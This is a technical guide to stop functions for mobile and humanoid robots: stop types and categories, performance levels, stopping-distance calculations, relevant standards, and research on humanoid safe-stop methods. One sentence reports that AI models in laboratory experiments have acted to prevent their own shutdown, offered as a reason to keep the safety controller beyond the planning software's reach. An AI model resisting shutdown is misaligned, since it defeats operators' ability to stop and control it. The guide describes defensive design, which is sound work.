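According to a note in the clause, the emergency stop also doesn't count as protection against unexpected start-up. A technician about to reach into the arm's joints has to disconnect the power and lock the switch rather than rely on the emergency stop button, because a colleague who doesn't know about the work could release the button.

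### Emergency, protective and normal stops

ISO 10218, the robot standard, has a separate clause for each of the three types of stop. Tables in the European editions match each clause to a legal requirement (CEN, 2025, for Part 2; the Slovak edition for Part 1). The tables refer to the old Machinery Directive, but the Regulation uses the same section numbers for stops.

| | Emergency stop | Protective stop | Normal stop |
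|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A person who sees danger | A safeguard, such as a scanner | A person or computer, as part of routine work |
| ISO 10218-1 clause | 5.4.2 | 5.4.3 | 5.4.4 |
| ISO 10218-2 clause | 5.6.2 | 5.6.3 | 5.6.4 |
| Legal requirement | 1.2.4.3, emergency stop | 1.2.4.2, operational stop | 1.2.4.1, normal stop |
| Power to the motors afterwards | Off | On and monitored, or off | Off |

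After a normal stop, the Regulation requires the machine to cut the energy supply to the motors concerned. If the work requires that supply to stay on, the Regulation allows an "operational stop", during which the control system must monitor and maintain the stop condition. This suits a robot that brakes for a passing picker twenty times an hour, since it can set off again without first powering up its drives.

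The normal stop is new in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, described the draft in *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), which traces the normal stop to section 1.2.4.1 of the Directive, which already required machines to have one. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, adds that the new function should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. It gives the example of stopping a robot safely at the end of a shift without the robot letting go of its load.

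People misuse the emergency stop when it is the only convenient way to switch a robot off. An emergency stop may brake harder than a routine shutdown requires, and someone has to reset it every time. Routine use also means that a pressed button no longer reliably signals a problem. If the night shift always leaves the button pressed, the morning technician has no reason to suspect that someone pressed it because the brakes were failing.

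### Whether a stop reduces the risk

ISO 13850 does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, or to hand-held and hand-operated machines. The Regulation has similar exceptions and gives two reasons why an emergency stop might not reduce the risk. Either it would not shorten the stopping time, or it would not make possible the special measures needed to deal with the danger. For example, a grinding wheel without a brake takes just as long to run down after an emergency stop as after a normal stop.

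The designer should ask whether an emergency stop would help with each hazard separately. On the example robot, it helps against the moving base and the moving arm. It does nothing about an overheating battery, and halting a burning robot between two racks of cardboard could make matters worse. The battery needs a separate safety measure, such as a temperature sensor that sends the robot to an open area before the battery catches fire. Even then, a person must be able to stop the robot on the way.

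Some robots, such as a humanoid that would fall over, become dangerous when they lose power. They still need an emergency stop, but it needs to shut them down in a different way ("Robots that are not safe when the power is cut").

### Where the devices go

The law does not fix the number or position of emergency stop devices. According to guidance from the European Commission (2015), their location depends on the size and layout of the machine, the number of operators, and where the danger zones, operating positions and maintenance points are. The devices must be clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible, because an emergency may leave only a split second to react.

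Emergency stop buttons at two diagonally opposite corners of the example robot are better than a single button on the back, which someone trapped at the front could not reach. With this layout, at least one button remains within reach when the robot stands with its side against a rack. Control devices normally have to be outside the danger zone, but section 1.2.2 of Annex III makes an exception for emergency stops where necessary. A mobile robot needs this exception because its danger zone moves with the buttons mounted on it.

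Buttons on the robot's body are also slow to reach when the robot is driving away. At the robot's top speed, a picker who starts 2 m behind it and walks at 1.6 m/s needs 20 seconds to catch up. The shift leader's wireless stop and fixed buttons at the ends of the aisles both help, provided that their signals reach the robot (see "Stopping a robot over a radio or network link").

Any device that can start the robot moving should also have an emergency stop. The draft that KAN described required every portable control station that could start motion, including tablets and smartphones, to have a three-position enabling button and an emergency stop that met ISO 13850. It required neither for devices that only displayed information.

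A touchscreen button does not qualify as an emergency stop device. ISO 13850 refers to IEC 60947-5-5, the standard for electrical emergency stop devices that latch mechanically, and a touchscreen button cannot latch this way. The priority table therefore treats the remote supervisor's on-screen stop as a normal stop. If the supervisor needs an emergency stop, the manufacturer has to install a physical button at the desk and a link reliable enough to carry its signal.

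The Regulation also requires the devices to withstand foreseeable forces, especially emergency stops, since people may hit them very hard. In narrow aisles, a more common problem is that cartons brush against the button and stop the robot unnecessarily. A shroud, which is a raised collar around the button, prevents this, but it must still let someone hit the button with the palm of a gloved hand.

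### What each device stops

The span of control is the part of the machinery that a particular emergency stop device acts on. ISO 13850 defines it as a "predetermined section", so it is chosen in advance by the designer rather than by the person pressing the button. The detailed rules are in clause 4.1.2, which the free preview does not include.

The example robot's emergency stop should span at least the whole robot, so a button on the body should stop the base and the arm together. If separate buttons stopped the wheels and the arm, someone caught between the arm and a rack would have to work out which to press.

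A robot's emergency stop may have to stop other equipment too. Section 1.2.4.4 of Annex III requires that, where machines work together, the stop controls be able to stop all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. For example, if a robot collecting crates from a conveyor stops with its arm over the belt and the conveyor keeps running, the next crate will hit the arm. The robot's emergency stop buttons should therefore also stop the conveyor whenever the robot is docked at it. For the same reason, when two robots carry a long load between them, the emergency stop on either one needs to stop both.

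A wider span is not always safer. A button that stops all forty robots in the warehouse would leave some of them in dangerous places, and would take so long to recover from that people would avoid pressing it. On the other hand, with a very narrow span a picker could press a button that has no effect on the robot causing the danger. A reasonable arrangement has three sizes of span:

- The buttons on a robot stop that robot and any equipment docked with it.
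- The fixed button at the end of an aisle stops every robot in the aisle.
- The wireless stop works on the robots assigned to the shift leader, whose numbers appear on the hand-held unit.

People should be able to tell from an emergency stop's position what it stops. This is easy for a button on the robot's body and harder for one on a wall, which needs a sign and floor markings to show the area it covers. A hand-held unit is the hardest case, because it looks the same wherever the shift leader carries it.

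### Choosing the stop category

The stop category describes what happens to the power during a stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines the categories.

| Category | What happens to the power | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts power to the motors at once | Yes |
| 1 | The motors brake under power, and the control system cuts the power once the machine has stopped | Yes |
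| 2 | The motors brake under power, and the power stays on | No |

Safety standards rule out category 2 for emergency stops because it leaves the power on, so only the control system keeps the machine still. A fault in a motor drive could set the robot moving again while somebody is freeing a trapped hand. For a protective stop, category 2 can be acceptable if a safety function monitors the standstill and cuts the power when it detects movement.

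The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on what the machine does when it suddenly loses power. Without mechanical brakes, the example robot would roll for 5.7 m after a category 0 stop, because a rolling resistance of 2% of its weight would slow it at only about 0.2 m/s². Spring-applied brakes, which need power to stay open and clamp when they lose it, prevent this but can tip the robot over. If the wheels lock on dry concrete, the robot may decelerate at around 5 m/s². With the arm raised and a crate in the gripper, its centre of gravity might be 0.9 m above the floor and 0.35 m behind the front wheels, in which case it would start to tip forward at about 3.8 m/s².

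A category 1 stop avoids both problems as long as the motors are working. The motors slow the robot at a steady 1.5 m/s², then the safety controller cuts the power and the spring brakes hold the robot in place. The designer has to plan for a motor drive that fails to brake while the robot is slowing.

The simplest precaution is a timer that cuts the power after a fixed time, such as 1.2 seconds, whether or not the robot has stopped. If a drive fails and the robot keeps going at full speed, it travels 2.70 m in total: 0.15 m before braking should begin, 1.8 m until the timer runs out, and 0.75 m under the spring brakes, assuming that they also slow it at 1.5 m/s². A safety controller that also monitors deceleration could detect after 0.2 seconds that the robot was not slowing down and apply the spring brakes then, which would reduce the total to 1.20 m. The better choice for this robot is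 a category 1 stop with monitored deceleration, which changes to category 0 if the controller detects a fault. The spring brakes should be weak enough not to tip the robot over.

The assessor should also check which edition of IEC 60204-1 each document cites. ISO 13850 cites the 2005 edition, but ISO 10218-1 cites the 2016 edition with its 2021 amendment.

### Choosing the performance level

ISO 10218-2 sets a default of PL c for the emergency stop, or SIL 1 on the comparable scale of safety integrity levels in IEC 62061. According to IBF Solutions, the default for the protective stop is higher, at PL d or SIL 2. The emergency stop can be less reliable, even though it has the highest priority, because people depend on the protective stop all day and the emergency stop is a backup for when something else has already gone wrong.

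A designer who wants a different level for a robot application can derive it from a risk assessment, which takes more work and documentation. KAN explains that Part 2's annex sets the risk parameters and thresholds for that assessment, but the designer may choose the method. The robot itself must meet the levels in Annex C of Part 1, with no option to derive different ones. Arms with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 N and a speed of up to 250 mm/s are Class I and have much lower requirements. An arm that lifts crates at normal working speed is Class II.

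If the emergency stops in a fleet of a hundred robots only just met PL c, they would have three dangerous failures every two years on average, compared with one if they only just met PL d. The difference matters because nobody notices a failed emergency stop until they press the button.

For the example robot, PL d costs little extra. The safety controller, motor drives and brakes also carry out the protective stop, so they must be good enough for PL d anyway, and only the buttons and their wiring could add cost. The stop fails if any one part fails, so the parts' failure rates add up. Suppose the button and wiring contribute 1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the drives and brakes 6 × 10⁻⁷. The sum is 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, within the range for PL d. A more expensive button would barely change the result, but slightly worse brakes could lower the whole function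 to PL c.

These levels apply to the arm. Those for the wheeled base come from ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks. An emergency stop shared by the arm and the base should meet the higher of the two levels.

### One signal from button to brake

ISO 13850 describes emergency stop equipment as typically having input, processing and output elements. On the example robot, these are the button, the safety controller, and the drives and brakes. Each element should be designed so that its failure stops the robot. The circuit therefore carries current while the robot is allowed to move, and the robot stops if that current is lost, whether because someone presses the button or because a cable is cut.

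1. The picker hits the button, which latches. Its stem mechanically forces two pairs of contacts open, even if one pair has lightly welded together.
2. Two separate circuits lose their current. The safety controller monitors both, so it can still stop the robot if one of them has a short circuit. If only one circuit opens, the controller stops the robot and treats the disagreement as a fault.
3. Two processors in the safety controller evaluate the signals independently. Either of them can trigger the stop, and neither waits for an answer from the planning software.
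4. The safety controller orders the motor drives to brake and monitors the deceleration. The drives now ignore any speed command from the planning software.
5. When the robot has stopped, or as soon as the controller detects a fault, it removes the drives' ability to produce torque and cuts the current that keeps the spring brakes open. The brakes clamp.
6. The safety controller reports the stop to the planning software and the fleet computer. Nothing in the stop depends on whether the report arrives.

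The Regulation also requires that engaging the device always trigger a stop command. In one common type of button, the contacts sit in a separate block clipped to the back, and vibration can shake that block loose. The button then still latches when pressed, but the contacts stay closed and the robot keeps driving. Self-monitoring contact blocks open the circuit if they come off, which makes them a sensible choice for robots that often drive over floor joints.

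### Keeping the stop out of the planning software's reach

The planning software may send stop requests to the safety controller and read its status, but it must not be able to write to the controller's memory, change its settings or install its updates. Otherwise a programming error, a badly trained model or an intruder in the planning computer could disable the stop. In some laboratory experiments, AI models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, and the same separation protects against that behaviour whatever its cause.

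In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a small version of this separation for robots that run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software framework. Their test robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, carried out inspections in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory. One subsystem planned the route and produced speed commands. A second subsystem monitored the laser scanner's distance readings and requested a stop when an obstacle came within 5 cm.

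A short program between the planner and the motors enforced the stop request. It normally passed the planner's speed commands through unchanged, but while a stop request was active it replaced each one with a command for zero speed. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's way during its run, and the robot stopped every time. In the simulation, the safety subsystem had to intervene repeatedly even after the researchers had adjusted the planner to avoid unsafe areas.

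The team also checked the logic mathematically. A model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, confirmed that whenever the safety subsystem registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. A separate proof showed that a model of the intermediate program outputs only zero speed while a stop request is active. These proofs are feasible because the safety subsystem has only one rule, and nobody could check a learned route planner in the same way.

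The property requires only that the robot "eventually" stop, because the model checker could not handle explicit time limits. A robot that took ten minutes to stop would therefore satisfy it, a serious limitation that Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. The 5 cm threshold would also be far too small for the warehouse robot. With a delay of 0.1 s and braking at 1.5 m/s², a robot can stop within 5 cm only if it is moving at less than about 0.27 m/s.

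Safe-ROS also falls short of an emergency stop as ISO 13850 defines it. A sensor triggers the stop, and the robot starts moving again when the stop requests cease, whereas an emergency stop has to hold until a person resets it. Sending a zero-speed command also leaves the motors powered, much like a category 2 stop. The prototype ran both subsystems on the same hardware with the same scanner, so a computer crash or a blinded scanner could have disabled both. The final version is meant to have separate processors and sensors. The example robot needs that separation from the start, with the safety controller acting directly on the drives and brakes, so that the stop works even when the planning computer has crashed.

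### Calculating the stopping distance

The distance the robot travels after someone presses the button is the distance it covers at full speed before braking begins plus the braking distance. In the example robot, braking begins 0.1 s after the press, and the designer might divide that delay as follows.

| Step | Assumed time | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The button's contacts open | 10 ms | 15 mm |
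| The safety controller reads the circuits and decides | 30 ms | 45 mm |
| The command reaches the motor drives | 20 ms | 30 mm |
| The drives build up braking torque | 40 ms | 60 mm |
| Total | 100 ms | 150 mm |

The robot therefore covers 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m before it starts to brake. Adding the braking distance of 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m gives a total of 0.90 m. Halving the speed would reduce the total to 0.26 m, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed. Lowering this robot's speed limit would shorten the stopping distance far more than buying a faster controller.

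The 0.90 m stopping distance does not include how far the robot travels while a person reacts. If a picker needs one second to notice the danger and hit the button, the robot travels another 1.5 m, for a total of 2.40 m. It would hit a man crouching 2 m in front of it before it stopped. This is the practical reason the emergency stop cannot replace the scanner, which has no human reaction delay.

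ISO 13855:2024 covers how to calculate the distance between a safeguard, such as a scanner, and the hazard. The basic calculation multiplies the person's approach speed by the total stopping time, then adds allowances, for example for someone reaching past the safeguard. The calculation does not apply to the position of emergency stop buttons, since they do not detect anyone approaching.

The standard uses an approach speed of 1.6 m/s for walking. The example robot has a delay of 0.1 s and then brakes for 1 s, so a person walking towards it covers 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 m before it stops. The robot itself travels 0.90 m in that time, so the scanner would have to detect the person at least 2.66 m away, plus any allowances. For a person standing still, 0.90 m plus the allowances would be enough.

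A 2.66 m field would constantly stop the robot in a busy aisle. The better way to shorten the field is to slow the robot down near people. At 0.5 m/s it stops in 0.43 s and 0.13 m, and the required distance drops to 0.83 m. Assuming that nobody walks towards a moving robot would also shorten the field, but the risk assessment would have to justify that assumption, which is hard to do for pickers who read labels as they walk.

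The calculation also assumes that the brakes always slow the robot at 1.5 m/s², which takes 450 N for the 300 kg robot. If it carries a 60 kg load and the braking force stays the same, the deceleration falls to 1.25 m/s², the braking distance rises to 0.90 m and the total stopping distance rises to 1.05 m. The designer should calculate with the heaviest load, the steepest slope and the most slippery floor that the instructions allow, and then measure the result. For the arm, ISO 10218-1 has a binding annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

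### What governs the wheels

The specific rules on stops in section 1.2.4 of Annex III apply to the example robot's arm but not to its driving, which section 3.3.3 exempts. The old Directive had the same exemption, probably written for machines whose driver already has a brake.

Section 3.3.3 requires that self-propelled machinery can slow down, stop, brake and stay in place safely under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions that the manufacturer allows for. Where safety requires it, the machine also needs a parking brake, and an emergency braking device with a fully independent control in case the main one fails or loses its energy supply. An autonomous machine must operate in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices at its edge, or have devices that detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. Robots that share warehouse aisles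 with pickers need the detection devices.

Section 3.3.3 describes the main brake as something "the driver" must be able to use, and the example robot has no driver. Read strictly, the section does not require a red button for the wheels of a driverless machine. Leaving the button out would still be unwise, because the wheels are also subject to the manufacturer's duty to reduce risks and to the general requirement in section 1.2.1 that nothing prevent the machine from stopping. ISO 13850 contains no exemption for driving either.

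The more specific technical rules are in Part 4 of ISO's *Industrial trucks* (ISO 3691-4, 2023), whose scope explicitly includes autonomous mobile robots. The contents list published by DIN, the German standards body, shows separate clauses on normal stops (4.1.26), operational stops (4.1.27) and braking (4.2). ISO has marked the 2023 edition for revision and is drafting the next one.

ISO 10218 cannot fill the gap because the correspondence table in the European edition of ISO 10218-1 marks the law's whole chapter on mobility as "Not covered".

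The technical file should therefore treat the red button as two functions with separate legal bases. For the arm, the manufacturer shows compliance with section 1.2.4.3 using ISO 10218 and ISO 13850. For the wheels, it shows compliance with sections 1.2.1 and 3.3.3 using ISO 3691-4 and the measured braking distances. Pressing the button starts both functions at the same moment, so the picker doesn't need to know the distinction.

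## Robots that are not safe when the power is cut

An emergency stop leaves the example robot with its motors off and its spring brakes clamped, which is safe for a wheeled base on a level floor. Some other machines need power to stay safe, and so does the example robot in a few situations. The designer can find these cases by considering what would happen if the power failed during each phase of the work. If something would fall, sag, roll away or block a way out, the designer has to decide what the robot should do before its power goes off.

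### What a loss of power does

A humanoid robot falls over when its power is cut. If it is 1.7 m tall and weighs 70 kg, and its centre of gravity drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases 549 joules, compared with the warehouse robot's 337.5 joules of kinetic energy at top speed. It can hit anyone within about 1.7 m, or further away if its arms are outstretched. Four-legged robots are lower but have the same problem. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, part of the developer documentation for the four-legged robot Spot, warns that abruptly cutting motor power makes the robot drop.

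A suction gripper drops its load when the vacuum fails. A 12 kg crate falling from 1.5 m reaches the floor in 0.55 seconds, too fast for most people to pull a foot away. Under section 1.2.6 of Annex III to the EU's Machinery Regulation, a power failure must not create a hazardous situation, and in particular must not cause the machine to drop anything it is holding. Software alone cannot meet this requirement, because it stops running when the battery fails. The usual solutions are mechanical, such as springs that hold the gripper closed, or a valve and a small tank that preserve the vacuum for a few minutes.

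Robot arms can also sag when the power is cut. Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* describes a "soft E-stop" that prevents this by leaving the motors powered, so despite its name it cannot serve as the emergency stop. The arm in Standard Bots' *Safety* instead prevents sagging with brakes that engage when the controller cuts the power after a controlled deceleration.

A vehicle that stops in an escape route becomes a danger if a fire starts. An emergency stop must still halt the example robot in a fire door, because someone may be under its wheels. The designer can make a stop in the doorway less likely by having the robot enter only when there is free space for it on the far side. People also need to be able to move the robot afterwards. If its rolling resistance is 2% of its weight, keeping it rolling on a level floor takes about 59 newtons, which one person can manage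 if the brakes have a manual release.

### Choosing the safe state

The designer has four basic choices, which differ mainly in how much of the robot must still work during an emergency.

| Choice | Where it fits | What must still work | What happens if that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | A braked wheeled base; any robot with nobody in reach | Only the brakes, if it has any | A robot without brakes may roll on |
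| Hold position under power | A humanoid with someone beside it | Balance control, joint sensors, motors and battery, for as long as the hold lasts | The robot falls |
| Lower to the ground, then cut power | A legged robot; an arm with a raised load | The same parts for a few seconds, plus a check that nobody is underneath | The robot or load drops the remaining distance |
| Move to a safe place, then cut power | A vehicle in a fire door or on a ramp | Navigation, scanner, steering and brakes | The robot stops somewhere unsuitable, or hits someone |

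The best choice is usually the one that depends on the fewest parts still working, provided it does not create a worse hazard. Moving to a safe place is rarely suitable for an emergency stop, because the robot's movement may be why someone pressed the button. Lowering the robot can also be dangerous, for example if a humanoid kneels on someone who has slipped beneath it. Holding position avoids both dangers, but only until the battery runs down. A humanoid therefore needs a planned sequence, such as holding position until a person confirms that the floor is clear, then kneeling, then cutting the power.

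Manufacturers handle emergency stops differently on broadly similar robots. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers one stop level that cuts power immediately and another in which the robot tries to stop and sit down first. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* for the X2 humanoid tells users to switch directly to "zero-torque mode" in an emergency, which means the motors no longer hold the joints. For an ordinary shutdown, the same guide has someone support the robot by its rear handle or rest its back against a chair, but neither support can be counted on in an emergency. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for the legged RBQ tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes. Since "has an emergency stop" could describe any of these, a buyer should ask what the robot's body does after the button is pressed.

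### The Siemens feasibility study

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (August 2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues, a team of four Siemens engineers, examine how much of a humanoid's stop existing standards can certify. They describe a work cell built around a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. They call machines that become safe when they lose power "fail-passive". A walking humanoid becomes unsafe when it loses power, so there is no established way to certify its stop, a problem they call the "fail-passive gap".

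The cell measured about 3 m by 1.5 m. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two workstations along a conveyor, which enclosed most of the space. An emergency stop button and a light curtain across the open side were wired to a safety controller outside the robot. The controller sent stop commands over a wireless link using the PROFIsafe safety protocol. A program on the robot's computer received the commands and signalled the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot then stood under power until someone cleared the cause of the stop and reset the system by hand.

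The engineers left out the contactors, heavy-duty switches that normally cut power to the motors, because cutting it would have made the robot fall. They then assessed each step in the chain to find where the established methods stopped working.

| Step | Time | Can existing standards assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Yes |
| The input module registers the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
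| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| The wireless link delivers the command | 30–39 ms; configured limit 192 ms | Yes |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | No |
| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | No |

Ding and colleagues add up the worst-case times to get about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with the measured wireless delay of 39 ms. A careful assessor would instead use the configured limit of 192 ms, after which the robot treats the link as lost, and get a total of 1.27 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 2.04 m in that time, so the light curtain would have to stand at least that far from the robot, plus allowances. This distance is longer than the shorter side of the cell. The robot's own movement towards the curtain adds to it, so the engineers propose restricting where and how fast the robot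 walks.

The performance levels in the study come from a different system. A published Siemens example, an emergency stop for an ordinary machine, has these probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour:

- 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ for detection
- 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ for evaluation by the safety controller
- 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ for the reaction, in which two contactors cut the power

The total of about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ is well within PL e. The parallel calculation under IEC 62061 gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, or SIL 3. Ding and colleagues use these figures to show what this class of detection and evaluation equipment can achieve. They did not recalculate them for their own cell, and they explicitly do not claim PL e for the humanoid. Without contactors, the humanoid's reaction step has no known failure rate, so nobody can calculate a total for the whole stop.

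The published tests covered the loss of communication. The engineers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and stayed upright. This is encouraging, but twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). The test plan also included people entering the cell and emergency stops while the robot was walking or handling the cube, with 20 to 30 trials per scenario. The engineers left the full measurements of stopping distance, false alarms and availability to a follow-up study.

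The main exclusion from the certified argument is everything on the robot itself, including the walking software and the computer, which is ordinary commercial hardware. An obstacle stop based on the robot's laser scanner is also excluded, because its performance level and its independence from the rest of the system had not been established. The argument also leaves open what happens to an object in the robot's hand when a stop interrupts its work.

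It is also unclear which stop category applies. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the balanced standstill to category 1, but the motors must stay powered for the robot to balance, which looks more like the prohibited category 2. Having the robot finish by kneeling and cutting its own power would resolve the category question.

### If the balancing software has failed

The balanced standstill depends on software that may have caused the emergency. If a picker presses the button because a humanoid is staggering after a fault in its walking software, a working safety controller will still send the stop command to that faulty software. None of the twelve trials tested this case, because the engineers introduced only faults outside the robot. They acknowledge the risk and recommend treating a balancing fault as a fall hazard that needs physical protection.

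Keeping a balancing robot powered during an emergency stop arguably does not conflict with the standards in principle, since ISO 13850 already lets some equipment keep running. A manufacturer could in theory show that a balancing controller reaches PL d. The controller would need a known failure rate, a way to detect faults within a fraction of a second, and a second controller that can take over before the robot tips. This evidence is hard to produce for a learned controller because nobody can list its faults in advance.

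In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate neural network to predict whether a stop will succeed, using simulated stops from many moments in a G1's task. The network can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a position from which it could no longer stop safely. At its most cautious setting, it detected 99.38% of the unsafe states in simulation but also misclassified 38% of the safe ones as unsafe. On five new runs of the real robot, a version of the monitor detected 94.1% of unsafe states.

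Accuracy above 99% does not by itself show that a monitor meets the requirements of SIL 2, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does. SIL 2, like PL d, means fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If a robot had to stop from an unsafe state once every 100 hours of work, a monitor that missed 0.62% of those states would fail 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, 62 times the limit, even without counting broken sensors or a crashed computer. Three of the Siemens engineers also worked on this paper, and in their later study they take the more cautious view that such a monitor does not by itself support certification.

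Another approach is to accept that some stops will end in a fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) uses two learned estimators to predict whether the robot can stop upright. If either predicts failure, the motors switch to damping, which resists movement without trying to keep the robot standing. The stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated stops from unfamiliar human movements, but it became much less reliable above 2 to 3 m/s.

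In a simulation close to the training conditions, the estimators approved 31 of 797 stops that then failed, and rejected about 10% of the stops that would have succeeded. Each false rejection would make the robot fall unnecessarily. On the real G1, the hardest of five movements led to failure in 28 of 30 attempts, while the three easiest led to one to three failures each. Long and colleagues did not record the robot's posture, so they inferred these failures from the estimators' own output, which makes the hardware result weaker evidence than the simulation.

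The stopping controller may also share a fault with the software it replaces, because in the training set-up it sends target speeds to an existing walking network. A defect in that network could cause both normal movement and the stop to fail.

A controller can also soften the fall. *SafeFall* (2025) describes one that stays inactive until a predictor classifies a fall as unavoidable, then moves the body to limit damage. In tests on a G1, the robot fared better with it than in unprotected falls. However, the controller is designed to protect the robot's sensors and joints, and a landing that does so could still injure someone. All of these methods can make dangerous falls rarer, but the designer still has to plan for a robot that falls without any control.

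### ISO 25785-1

A machine-specific standard for these robots is being developed. In its notice of the proposal, BSI, the British standards body, said existing standards do not suffice because ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. A parallel ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots.

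The draft, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They include two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance, with any number of arms. The example robot is outside the draft's scope because it stands on its own with the power off. "Industrial" means used in a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, as most warehouses do.

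The draft does not cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not apply to a humanoid that a person steers remotely the whole time. It also excludes industrial floor cleaners and robots that people ride or wear. It leaves out largely the same hazards as ISO 10218, plus those of climbing vertical surfaces. A separate Part 2 will cover integrating the robot into a complete application.

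ISO approved the project in May 2025. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when committee members comment on the text. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. It quoted Carole Franklin of A3, who said the target for publication was about May 2028 and called the 36-month schedule fast. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, counts three years from July 2025, which would put publication in mid-2028. The standard still needs an ISO-wide vote and final approval, and serious disagreement at either stage could delay it.

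European manufacturers may have to wait longer for the standard to give them a presumption of conformity, because that depends on a later listing in the Official Journal. DIN already plans to adopt the standard as DIN EN ISO 25785-1, but adoption alone is not enough. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was listed 19 months after publication. A similar delay would put this listing at the end of 2029.

### What a maker can rely on until then

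Without a standard to cite, a manufacturer has to use ISO 12100 to assess the risk of the robot falling and explain in the technical file why its own measures are sufficient. It can still use ISO 13849-1 and ISO 13850 for sensors, buttons and an external safety controller, as the Siemens study shows. It should not cite the committee draft as proof, because the text may change. However, getting access to the draft through a national standards body and reading it can prevent an expensive redesign.

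The most dependable protection today is to keep people where a falling robot cannot hit them. A fence with an interlocked gate does this with well-understood parts. The gate should stay locked until the robot has come to rest. If nobody can be hit, cutting the power at once damages only the robot, and the designer can use ordinary contactors with a known failure rate.

A light curtain needs more space. Suppose the 1.7 m humanoid is standing still, the curtain and contactors take 0.1 seconds to cut the power, and the fall lasts one second. A person walking towards the robot covers 1.76 m in those 1.1 seconds and must still be 1.7 m away when the fall ends, so the curtain must be about 3.5 m from the robot, plus allowances. If the robot is walking towards the curtain, the distance must be greater. Many factories will not have this much room, which is a strong commercial reason to solve the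 balancing problem.

Better onboard computers will help with part of this problem. In June 2026, NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, a computing platform that it says outside assessors have checked against functional safety standards. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people. Even if a robot detects people reliably, it could still fall when it stops for them.

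### A hazard and a withdrawn permission

A robot sometimes has to stop work although nothing is wrong with it, such as when a customer cancels an order, a shift ends, or the warehouse closes an aisle for stocktaking. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine *Automation World*, points out that withdrawn permission differs from a fault or hazard, and that a safe action can still be unauthorised. If the example robot carefully carries a crate to the wrong customer's lorry, it endangers nobody but acts without permission.

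A hazard and a withdrawn permission call for different responses. When there is a hazard, any further movement may injure someone, so the robot stops first and people deal with the load afterwards. When permission is withdrawn, the robot can usually keep moving for a few more seconds, and stopping halfway may create a new problem. An emergency stop for every cancelled order would leave crates hanging in the air and make technicians do many unnecessary resets. The opposite mistake is worse, because a robot that treats an emergency as a cancelled order might finish placing its crate while somebody's hand is under it. If the robot cannot tell which signal it has received, it should stop immediately.

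The designer therefore needs to approve an exit for each phase of the task, meaning a short, fixed sequence that ends in a safe state. Some of these exits may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, but advises checking whether they cover every phase. For example, a general "hold" state might be adequate for a conveyor but leave a crate half over the edge of a shelf.

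The exits should be defined in advance, rather than devised by the planning software when permission is withdrawn. If the software could decide what counts as finishing safely, it could carry on with most of the job after losing permission to do it. The exits should be stored on the robot so that they still work if permission is withdrawn because of a suspected intruder in the fleet computer.

### A pick-and-place task, phase by phase

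Suppose the example robot moves a 12 kg crate, 60 cm long, from a conveyor to a shelf 1.5 m high. The designer might approve the following exits, each with a time limit.

| Phase | Approved exit | Limit | Reason not to stop on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the conveyor | Drive to the nearest parking bay, then cut power | 20 s | The robot may be in a doorway |
| Reach for the crate | Withdraw the empty arm, then park | 2 s | The next crate could hit the arm |
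| Grip and lift | Set the crate back on the stopped conveyor, release it, withdraw the arm | 4 s | The crate would hang from the gripper |
| Carry | Park with the crate resting on the base | 20 s | The robot may block the aisle |
| Place on the shelf | Push the crate in if at least 35 cm is on the shelf; otherwise return it to the base | 5 s | The crate could tip off the edge |
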